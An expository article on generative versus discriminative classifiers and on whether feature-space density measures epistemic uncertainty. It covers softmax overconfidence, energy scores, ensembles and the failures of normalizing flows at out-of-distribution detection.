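# Generative versus discriminative classifiers and feature-space density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty

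## What do generative and discriminative classifiers model, and what is epistemic uncertainty?

A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability for each class, and the top probability can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes fitting a simple probability density to the network's features after training, which takes little compute, and treating low density as a warning. The paper claims that this density captures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty from lack of knowledge, better than the network's output probabilities do.

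The density in this proposal comes from a generative classifier and the output probabilities from a discriminative one. Statisticians have compared the two families since the 1970s, mostly by their error rates.

### Two kinds of classifier

A classifier takes an input x, say a list of measurements or pixel values, and assigns it a label y from a fixed set of classes. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, and nothing else. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, together with p(y), the frequency of each class. Bayes' rule then turns these into class probabilities:

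p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ_y p(x|y) p(y)

The denominator p(x) is the density of inputs regardless of class. It is the same for every class, so finding the most likely class does not require it. A discriminative classifier does not model p(x).

The difference is easiest to see in two classifiers that give the same class probabilities. Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) is a generative classifier that models each class as a Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. Fitting it means computing, for each class k, the mean μ_k and the share of examples π_k, along with a covariance matrix Σ that records how widely the measurements spread and how they vary together. Suppose that two classes share one Σ. Dividing one posterior by the other and taking the logarithm gives

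log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=2|x)] = wᵀx + b

with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and b = log(π₁/π₂) − ½μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ + ½μ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₂. The log-odds are linear in x. Each Gaussian also contains a factor exp(−½xᵀΣ⁻¹x), which makes the density die away at a distance, but the factor is identical for both classes and so cancels. (With a separate covariance for each class it does not cancel, and the boundary between the classes curves.)

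Logistic regression, the standard discriminative classifier, assumes the linear log-odds that this derivation arrives at. It fits w and b directly to make the training labels as probable as possible, with no assumption about how x is distributed. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington (2008) set out the algebra and point out that a family of within-class distributions besides the Gaussian leads to the same linear form. Many different densities are therefore compatible with a fitted logistic regression, so we can't recover p(x) from it.

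A class probability can be close to 1 where the density p(x) is close to 0. For example, suppose a measurement x is normally distributed with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, whose means are −1 and +1. The log-odds in favour of the +1 class are then 2x. At x = 0, each class has probability 0.5 and p(x) is about 0.24, its maximum. At x = 10, the +1 class has a probability above 0.99999999, but p(x) is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A logistic regression fitted to plenty of data from these classes would learn nearly the same log-odds and probabilities, but it would not estimate p(x).

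The near-certainty at x = 10 is correct if the two Gaussians are exactly right. But hardly any training examples would fall that far out, so if the Gaussians were wrong there, we could not have detected it from the data.

### Fewer examples or lower error

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against modelling p(x|y) when the only goal is classification, because one should not solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. By 2001, there was a near-consensus that discriminative methods were preferable. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) examined this preference by comparing logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats features as independent within each class. For continuous features, the paper's version of naive Bayes is GDA with a shared diagonal covariance matrix.

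Their theory only partly supports the consensus. With unlimited data, logistic regression attains the error of the best linear classifier. Naive Bayes also draws a linear boundary, so in the limit it can tie with logistic regression but not beat it, and it will usually do worse when its assumptions are wrong. But naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n examples to approach its own limiting error, where n is the number of features, whereas logistic regression needs on the order of n. Naive Bayes may need fewer because it estimates each feature's parameters separately, by counting or averaging, and about log n examples are enough to make all of those estimates accurate at once. Accurate parameters do not guarantee accurate predictions, so Ng and Jordan also need a condition that holds roughly when a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class.

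So the generative classifier should be more accurate on small training sets and the discriminative one on large ones. Experiments on 15 standard datasets, each averaged over 1,000 random splits into training and test data, mostly matched this prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show whether it would with more examples.

Xue and Titterington reran the experiments and doubted that the result was general. On the eight continuous datasets, they found both regimes every time with a diagonal covariance matrix, but in only six of the eight with a full shared covariance matrix. With the full matrix, GDA did better than logistic regression on small training sets and about equally well on large ones. They concluded that no general rule settles the choice, which depends on how much one trusts the assumed form of p(x,y) compared with that of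 p(y|x). The fast learning rate is also specific to naive Bayes. GDA with a full covariance matrix does not share it because, as Ng and Jordan note, the estimated matrix cannot be inverted until the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of features. This matters for neural networks, which have hundreds or thousands of features.

Two later papers extended the comparison to deep learning. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved the log n and n rates for more than two classes, then fitted naive Bayes and logistic regression to the features of pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting, and both regimes appeared when the network's pretraining was supervised. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on nine text datasets.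 Only the discriminative model kept improving with more data when the models had one layer. With twelve layers, the generative models did better when labels were scarce, but their lead shrank as the data grew.

Most of this work evaluates classifiers by their accuracy, which doesn't measure how well they model p(x). GDA could be less accurate than logistic regression and still give a density that identifies unusual inputs, or be more accurate but give a density that is badly wrong away from the class boundary.

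### Why deep learning went discriminative, and what that left behind

Since 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks the standard tool for image classification, deep classifiers have been overwhelmingly discriminative. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives the main reasons. Discriminative training scaled well for accuracy on data like the training data, while the generative models of the time were too weak to model data as complicated as photographs. Large labelled datasets also favour discriminative models, according to Ng and Jordan's analysis. Generative classifiers also need more computation, since they normally have to evaluate the input once for every candidate class. One built on a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) has to evaluate several noisy copies of the input for each class. Stronger image and text generators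 have lately revived interest in deep generative classifiers, but discriminative networks remain the default.

Such a network has two parts. Most of its layers together compute a function f that turns the input x into a vector of features, z = f(x), and the space of these vectors is the feature space. The last layer, or softmax head, computes one score per class, the logit a_k = w_kᵀz + b_k, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

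p(y=k|x) = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

This is logistic regression with more than two classes, applied to z instead of x. After training, an engineer can also fit GDA to the same feature vectors to get a density q(z) alongside the softmax probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues do this, keeping the softmax head for classification and using GDA only for its density.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses two examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin is uncertain whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili and is told that "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail" may be just as uncertain which it is. A probability of one half describes both cases, but the uncertainty has different sources. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes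 from randomness in the process, and watching more tosses does not remove it. Uncertainty about the word comes from ignorance, so it is epistemic and can be removed by checking a dictionary. Both kinds can be present at once, as with the coin in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), whose chance of heads is unknown. Repeated tosses give an estimate of that chance, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, but the next toss stays as random as before.

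The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity in the input matters when a system can decline to answer or ask for more data. It may not matter much if the system has to answer every question. Labeling an input with high epistemic uncertainty gives the model new information, whereas labeling a hopelessly blurred image adds little, however uncertain the prediction was.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a natural way to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using generative classifiers. Where the class distributions overlap, the evidence supports more than one class and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Where p(x) is low, there is little evidence for any class, so low density acts as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. In the example with means −1 and +1, x = 0 is a point of conflict and x = 10 is a point of ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman are cautious about relying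 on density because it is hard to estimate and usually requires a lot of data, and because one must still choose a density model and a threshold below which an input counts as unfamiliar.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the setup. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, in which case the seemingly irreducible noise was due to a missing feature.

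### The entropy decomposition and deep ensembles

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from a Bayesian picture. Write ω for the network's weights and D for the training data. Many settings of the weights fit D about equally well, and a distribution p(ω|D) says how plausible each one is. Averaging their predictions gives an overall prediction for the input x. Its entropy H measures how evenly it spreads probability over the classes, from zero when one class has it all to 1 bit for an even split between two. This predictive entropy divides exactly into two terms:

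H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E_{p(ω|D)} [ H[Y | x, ω] ]

The last term is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight settings, and it is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The term I is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much learning the true label is expected to reveal about the right weights. It is large when plausible weight settings give definite but conflicting predictions, and it is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues add that interpreting the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty makes sense only for inputs that the data source could produce. For an input with probability zero, the true frequency of each label is undefined.

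Nobody can compute p(ω|D) exactly for a large network. The common approximation is a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained on the same data from different random starts and treated as samples of plausible weights. Suppose an ensemble has two members and the task has two classes. If both members output 0.5 for each class, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the expected entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. If each member instead puts all its probability on a different class, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, so predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the expected entropy is now zero and the mutual information is 1 bit.

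A single network is an ensemble of one, so its mutual information is zero for every input. Under this decomposition, all of its softmax entropy is aleatoric, which agrees with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's conclusion that a standard network captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. But an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one network, and much of the appeal of feature density is that it needs only one.

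Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, report experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so both tended to rank the same inputs as most uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Mutual information is one definition of the epistemic part, but Kirchhof and colleagues list several rivals, including distance from the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

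### How researchers test a measure

No dataset includes the true epistemic uncertainty of each input, so researchers mostly test a proposed measure on a substitute task, detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. These are inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A typical experiment trains a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, then checks whether the uncertainty score is higher for images from another dataset than for CIFAR-10 test images.

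The usual metric for OOD detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Papers often print it as a percentage. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it requires no threshold. It therefore doesn't show whether a workable threshold could be chosen in advance without OOD examples.

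AUROC also depends heavily on the foreign dataset. Photographs of house numbers are "far" OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, since they resemble none of its classes. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes of animals, vehicles and objects, are "near" OOD and generally harder to tell apart from the training data. An AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers is therefore a much weaker result than 0.95 on CIFAR-100.

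## Why can a softmax classifier be confident about inputs unlike its training data?

A softmax head is trained to distinguish the known classes. Its probabilities always sum to one over those classes, so it can indicate that an input belongs to none of them only by spreading probability fairly evenly. The training task doesn't require an even spread on unfamiliar inputs, and a confident output on such an input is sometimes the correct posterior.

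### A confident posterior where there is no data

If the two equally common Gaussian classes in the earlier example, each with variance 1, instead have means of −2 and +2, the log-odds in favour of the +2 class are 4x.

| x | Probability of the +2 class | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 20 | practically 1 | about 10⁻⁷¹ |

The input x = 0 lies halfway between the classes, x = 2 is a typical member of one of them, and x = 20 is 18 standard deviations from the nearer mean. Softmax entropy ranks x = 0 as the most uncertain and x = 20 as the least. The density at x = 20 is about 70 orders of magnitude lower than at the other two points, which marks it as the least familiar input. But p(0) is about a quarter of p(2), so density alone would not identify x = 0 as ambiguous.

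GDA would be just as confident as a softmax classifier at x = 20, because that value is e⁸⁰ times as likely under the +2 class as under the −2 class. That confidence is justified if x came from one of the two classes, but this is doubtful, and only p(x) helps assess it. A generative classifier helps here because it also provides p(x), not because its class probabilities are less extreme.

### What softmax training leaves undetermined

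One might hope to recover p(x) from a trained softmax classifier anyway, since its logits contain more information than its probabilities. But adding the same quantity c(x) to every logit has no effect on the probabilities:

exp(a_k(x) + c(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x) + c(x)) = exp(a_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x))

*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that c(x) can be any function of the input. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. This loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so two networks whose logits differ only by c(x) have the same loss on every labelled dataset, however large.

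In the two-Gaussian example, the logits 2x and −2x give the right log-odds, and so do 2x − x²/2 − 3.61 and −2x − x²/2 − 3.61, which are the logarithms of p(x|y)p(y) for the two classes. Exponentiating and adding the second pair gives p(x). Doing the same with the first pair gives e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ, which is smallest at x = 0 and grows without limit in both directions. This sum can't be rescaled into a density because the area under its curve is infinite.

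In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used the logits to define a joint density, p(x,y) = exp(a_y(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total equal one. Adding the same amount to every logit at an input leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes p(x) there. Classification training does not set this amount, so their method, JEM, adds a loss term that fits p(x) to the data.

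### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits of an ordinary classifier without any such extra training. With its temperature setting at 1, the energy score is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(a_k(x))

and high energy marks an input as OOD. The negative energy, or log-sum-exp of the logits, is a smooth version of the largest logit. Liu and colleagues call the score "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs, because if p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, then log p(x) and −E(x) differ only by a constant.

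That equation defines a density from the energy, but it does not show that this density resembles the one the data came from. Liu and colleagues argue that it should, because training raises the correct logit on training examples, and this logit dominates the sum. But the loss on an example is −a_y(x) − E(x), which stays the same if all the logits fall by the same amount. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) explains that fitting a density by maximum likelihood also raises the energy at points sampled from the model. Classifier training does not include this step.

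Taking the logarithm of the softmax and averaging over the K classes shows what the energy score adds:

log Σ_k exp(a_k(x)) = (1/K) Σ_k a_k(x) − (1/K) Σ_k log p(y=k|x)

The last term depends only on the class probabilities. Any other information in the energy score comes from the mean logit, which cross-entropy does not constrain. With the logits 2x and −2x, the mean logit is zero everywhere, and the negative energy is 0.69 at x = 0, 4.0 at x = 2 and 40 at x = 20. Of the three inputs, x = 20 would therefore score as the most familiar.

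The case for the energy score is therefore empirical. Softmax confidence, the largest class probability, depends only on differences between logits, and it saturates near 1. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a network's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, a much clearer gap. They also set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and counted how many images from six OOD datasets passed. Using energy instead of softmax confidence cut this false positive rate from 51% to 33% on average. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues, who also trained networks on CIFAR-10, found that the AUROCs of energy and softmax entropy differed by no more than about half a point on three OOD datasets.

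The advantage of energy over the largest logit alone also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that energy did better on MobileNetV3 but worse on the Swin Transformer. One possible source of error is that some classes receive larger logits than others throughout training. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, so that an input does not look familiar merely because the network assigned it to such a class.

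Restricting the network can bring the energy score closer to a density. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) acknowledge that the energy score need not reflect the log-likelihood. Their method forces the features and the class weight vectors to have length one, and assumes that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, centred on its weight vector. If all classes are also equally common and equally spread out, the log-sum-exp of the logits equals the log density of the features, up to a scale and a constant. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the method reduced the average false positive rate on far-OOD data to 15%, from 38% with the energy score. But training still maximises only p(y|z), so the real features may not follow the assumed distribution, and the equality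 may not hold for them.

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a network to assign low energy to its training images and high energy to a large collection of other images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal outcome of this training is equivalent to a classifier that distinguishes the training set from the other collection. Such a classifier compares an input's density under the two sets of images, and the input can be improbable under both.

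### ReLU networks far from the data

In the two-Gaussian example, the classifier's confidence at x = 20 matched the correct posterior. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks becomes confident far from the data whatever the correct posterior is.

The theorem concerns networks that use the ReLU activation function, max(0, t), between linear layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region r the logits are V_r x + a_r, a linear function of the input plus a constant. If no matrix V_r has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of one class at αx approaches 1 as the factor α goes to infinity.

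As α increases from 1, the point αx moves outward from x along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in a single region. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. The rows differ, so for almost every x one logit has the highest rate. Its lead over the others grows linearly with α, which pushes its softmax probability toward 1. Dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

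Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, and a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is a more important restriction because pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. To test how much this matters, they multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images for each of four training datasets. The failure can therefore still occur when pixel values are limited, although the theorem no longer guarantees it.

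Discriminative training alone does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, trained with the same cross-entropy loss, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data, because its logits are weighted sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points. In the two-Gaussian example, its predicted probability would eventually return to 0.5 as x increased, even though the Gaussian posterior stays near 1.

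### When an ensemble helps

Several networks trained on the same data will mostly agree near that data, because the loss penalises errors there, but they can extrapolate differently elsewhere. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five softmax models on a one-dimensional problem. Between −2 and 2, where inputs were out of distribution, a single model's entropy could be high or low. Entropy was reliably high only near ±4, where the classes overlapped. The ensemble's mutual information was high only for the out-of-distribution inputs.

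They use this in Proposition 5.2 to argue against relying on a single network's softmax entropy. Suppose the mutual information at an input x₁ exceeds that at x₂ by more than δ, while the predictive entropies at the two inputs differ by at most ε. Then training has a positive probability of producing a network whose softmax entropy is lower at x₁ than at x₂ by more than δ − ε.

The proof uses the decomposition of predictive entropy into mutual information plus the mean softmax entropy of the ensemble members. For example, suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both have a predictive entropy of 0.60, with mutual information of 0.40 at x₁ and 0.05 at x₂. The mean softmax entropies are then 0.20 and 0.55. Since the mean is 0.35 lower at x₁, at least one member's entropy must be at least 0.35 lower there. That member is more confident about x₁, even though the ensemble's mutual information shows higher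 epistemic uncertainty there. Someone who trains a single network can't tell whether it is such a member.

This argument depends on the two predictive entropies being similar. If they were instead 0.90 at x₁ and 0.10 at x₂, with the same mutual information as before, the mean softmax entropies would be 0.50 and 0.05, and the average network would correctly be less confident about x₁. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with few ambiguous images favour entropy in this way. The proposition also uses mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, so it does not directly apply to density.

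Ensembles can also fail to detect an unfamiliar input. Logistic regressions fitted to plenty of data from the two Gaussians would all have a slope near 4, so they would all be nearly certain at x = 20, and their mutual information would be close to zero. Only the density would show that the input is unfamiliar.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the analysis of Hein and colleagues to ensembles of ReLU networks. They showed that as a single input feature grows without limit, the ensemble's mutual information, predictive entropy and largest averaged class probability all settle at fixed values. This assumes that every logit depends on every feature in the region each network ends up in. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance from the data. Mutual information may still settle at a high value if the members settle on different classes, and the ensemble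 would then detect the input.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also disappear because the individual networks improve. Andreas Kirsch, who co-wrote the DDU paper, described how in a 2021 working note. If training made every network give equal probabilities to all classes on OOD inputs, each network's output would correctly reflect its uncertainty. But the outputs would also agree, so their mutual information would be zero. Kirsch hypothesized that ensemble disagreement is not a generally useful measure for OOD detection, and that its value depends on the models.

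### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

Softmax confidence carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that it detects OOD inputs with AUROCs of 75% to 99% on image datasets, where chance would give 50%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute the success of softmax confidence to two tendencies of trained networks.

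A softmax classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how the classes are arranged in feature space. Cross-entropy training tends to give the class weight vectors w_k similar lengths and spread them out evenly, with each class's features clustered around its own vector. This leaves a large region between the clusters where no class scores much higher than the others. To test the effect of this arrangement, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three classes of MNIST digits, some with the weight vectors frozen in uneven positions. All the networks had a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained vectors were good at detecting images of clothing as out-of-distribution (OOD).

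The other tendency is that deep networks filter out whatever does not help to distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks the patterns the filters respond to, or has them in unusual combinations. Its feature vector z is therefore shorter and less aligned with any w_k. Ignoring the bias, each logit is

a_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. Shortening z shrinks every logit and evens out the probabilities. Pearce and colleagues give a simplified formula for K classes, in which the top probability is 1 / (1 + (K−1) exp(−‖z‖(1/(K−1) + cos θ))), with θ the smallest of the angles. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points straight along a class vector gets a probability of 0.9999. If the length falls to 3 and the cosine to 0.6, the probability drops to 0.48.

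In one demonstration, a network trained on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels was given more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it was most confident about were noisy but contained features that resembled digits.

This explanation casts doubt on examples like x = 20. In one dimension there are no patterns to filter, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify an ordinary input, which also magnifies its features, whereas an unfamiliar photograph is not a magnified version of a familiar one. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports supporting evidence from eight datasets of images and text. As inputs differed more from the training data, predictions usually moved closer to the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. The features shrank in the later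 layers, so the output depended mostly on the networks' constant bias terms. The trend did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Shrinking features may also explain why the energy score works as well as it does. Smaller logits produce a smaller log-sum-exp, so unfamiliar images can get high energy even though the network has not learned a density.

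Pearce and colleagues show that, for natural images, a softmax output partially reflects epistemic uncertainty without any modification to the network, contrary to the claim that it cannot do so at all. But the tendencies they describe do not always hold, as the clipped noise images of Hein and colleagues show. They are also less reassuring for inputs such as medical measurements, which may have no fixed upper limit and offer fewer patterns to filter. Ulmer and Cinà cite an earlier study of patient data in which uncertainty methods struggled to detect OOD groups.

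The answer also applies only to datasets with little ambiguity, as Pearce and colleagues make clear. A low top probability can mean that an image is unfamiliar or that it could belong to two known classes, and the softmax output does not distinguish the two. When many training images are ambiguous, the network correctly learns to give them high-entropy predictions, so an unfamiliar image with the same entropy cannot be told apart from them by its entropy.

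Even on relatively unambiguous data, density detected OOD inputs better than softmax entropy in Pearce and colleagues' own experiments, with a mean AUROC of 92.6% against 88.4%. They trained networks on each of five image datasets, used the other four as OOD data, and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the final-layer features. An input counts as uncertain by its softmax output only if its features fall closer to a decision boundary than those of most training examples. Its density is low wherever its features fall outside the training clusters, including far beyond a cluster on the side away from the boundary.

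Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax extrapolation and ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap between density and a perfect score, to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of training images. No score computed from the features, whether density or softmax-based, can tell such images apart from training images. This attribution assumes that the Gaussian mixture estimated the density well, since a poor fit would also lower the score. The gap almost disappeared for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five specialised image datasets. For these networks, density had a mean AUROC of 100.0%, but softmax entropy already reached 99.5%.

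## Why not model the density of the raw input?

A softmax classifier does not estimate the input density p(x). In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a second model to estimate it and rejecting any input whose density is low. Deep generative models later made it possible to estimate the density of whole photographs, but the method performed poorly in the first careful tests of these models.

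### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared the densities it gave to CIFAR-10 test images and to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector f(x) of the same size. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution with density p_Z, and the density of an image follows exactly:

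log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The usual unit for such results is bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
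| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model trained on animals and vehicles therefore gives a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density it gives a typical animal or vehicle.

The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images do not explain the result. Models trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet also assigned higher density to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a small set of hidden variables, so the problem is not specific to Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of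 five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that, with flows trained on CIFAR-10, density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow and 6.0% for RealNVP, a similar flow. Both values are far below the 50% expected by chance, so density separates the two datasets quite well, but it is usually higher for the house numbers. Reversing the score would not fix this, because flows trained on house numbers correctly give CIFAR-10 images lower density, with AUROCs above 98%. When the flows trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on celebrity faces, their AUROCs were only 53% to 56%, which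 is nearly useless in either direction.

### What the models learn about pixels

Part of the explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If we fit a Gaussian to widely spread data and then score a second dataset with the same mean and a smaller spread, the second dataset gets the higher average density because its points are closer to the peak.

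Nalisnick and colleagues showed that something similar holds for a restricted version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Expanding log p(x) to second order around the shared mean x₀ gives, for foreign data with covariance Σ_q and training data with covariance Σ_p,

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p) }

For the restricted Glow, the curvature of log p is negative, so foreign data with lower variance than the training data should get a higher average log-likelihood. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The approximation therefore predicts higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the trained model's weights, apart from degenerate cases. It also predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and fading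 did raise it. The expansion is admittedly crude, and the result does not carry over directly to the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows instead. Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers, each of which splits the image into two sets of pixels. The layer leaves one set, x_id, as it is and feeds it to a neural network, which outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for the other set:

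y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

The volume term is the sum of the values of s, so training favors large scales. But large scales also magnify what remains after the shift, and large outputs are improbable under the Gaussian. The layer can have both a large scale and a small output only if −t closely predicts the hidden pixels. So an image gets a high likelihood when the flow can predict some of its pixels from the rest.

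Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether a photograph shows a truck or a house number. A flow trained on clothing could fill in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, which were not in its training data. House numbers and flat colours are especially easy to predict because they contain large uniform patches. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid half of the image at a time, they found a second way a flow can predict pixels easily. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it, which requires no knowledge of clothing or digits.

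Hiding pixels in a different order or adding a narrow layer to the prediction network made these tricks harder. With these changes, a flow trained on clothing gave digits lower likelihood than clothing, as it should. With faces and house numbers, the same changes narrowed the gap but did not produce a reliable detector.

More training data of the same kind may not stop a model from assigning high density to out-of-distribution images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of out-of-distribution images. The construction moves probability from elsewhere into small regions around those images. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.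 Even generative training therefore constrains p(x) only weakly away from the training data.

Training a flow to lower the likelihood of one chosen foreign dataset worked for that dataset but not reliably for others. A flow that learned to separate CIFAR-10 from images of faces still assigned images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### High density is not the same as typical

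A model can assign an image a high density and still almost never generate one like it. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions peaks at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √d from the mean because volume grows so quickly with distance. With d = 3,072, that distance is about 55, and the density at the mean is roughly 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers can have high density under a model without being typical of its samples. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number, even though it assigns house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The paper's test therefore treats unusually high density as suspicious too. It averages −log p(x) over a batch of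 M images and rejects the batch if the average is too far, in either direction, from the average on the training set. They set the threshold using held-out data.

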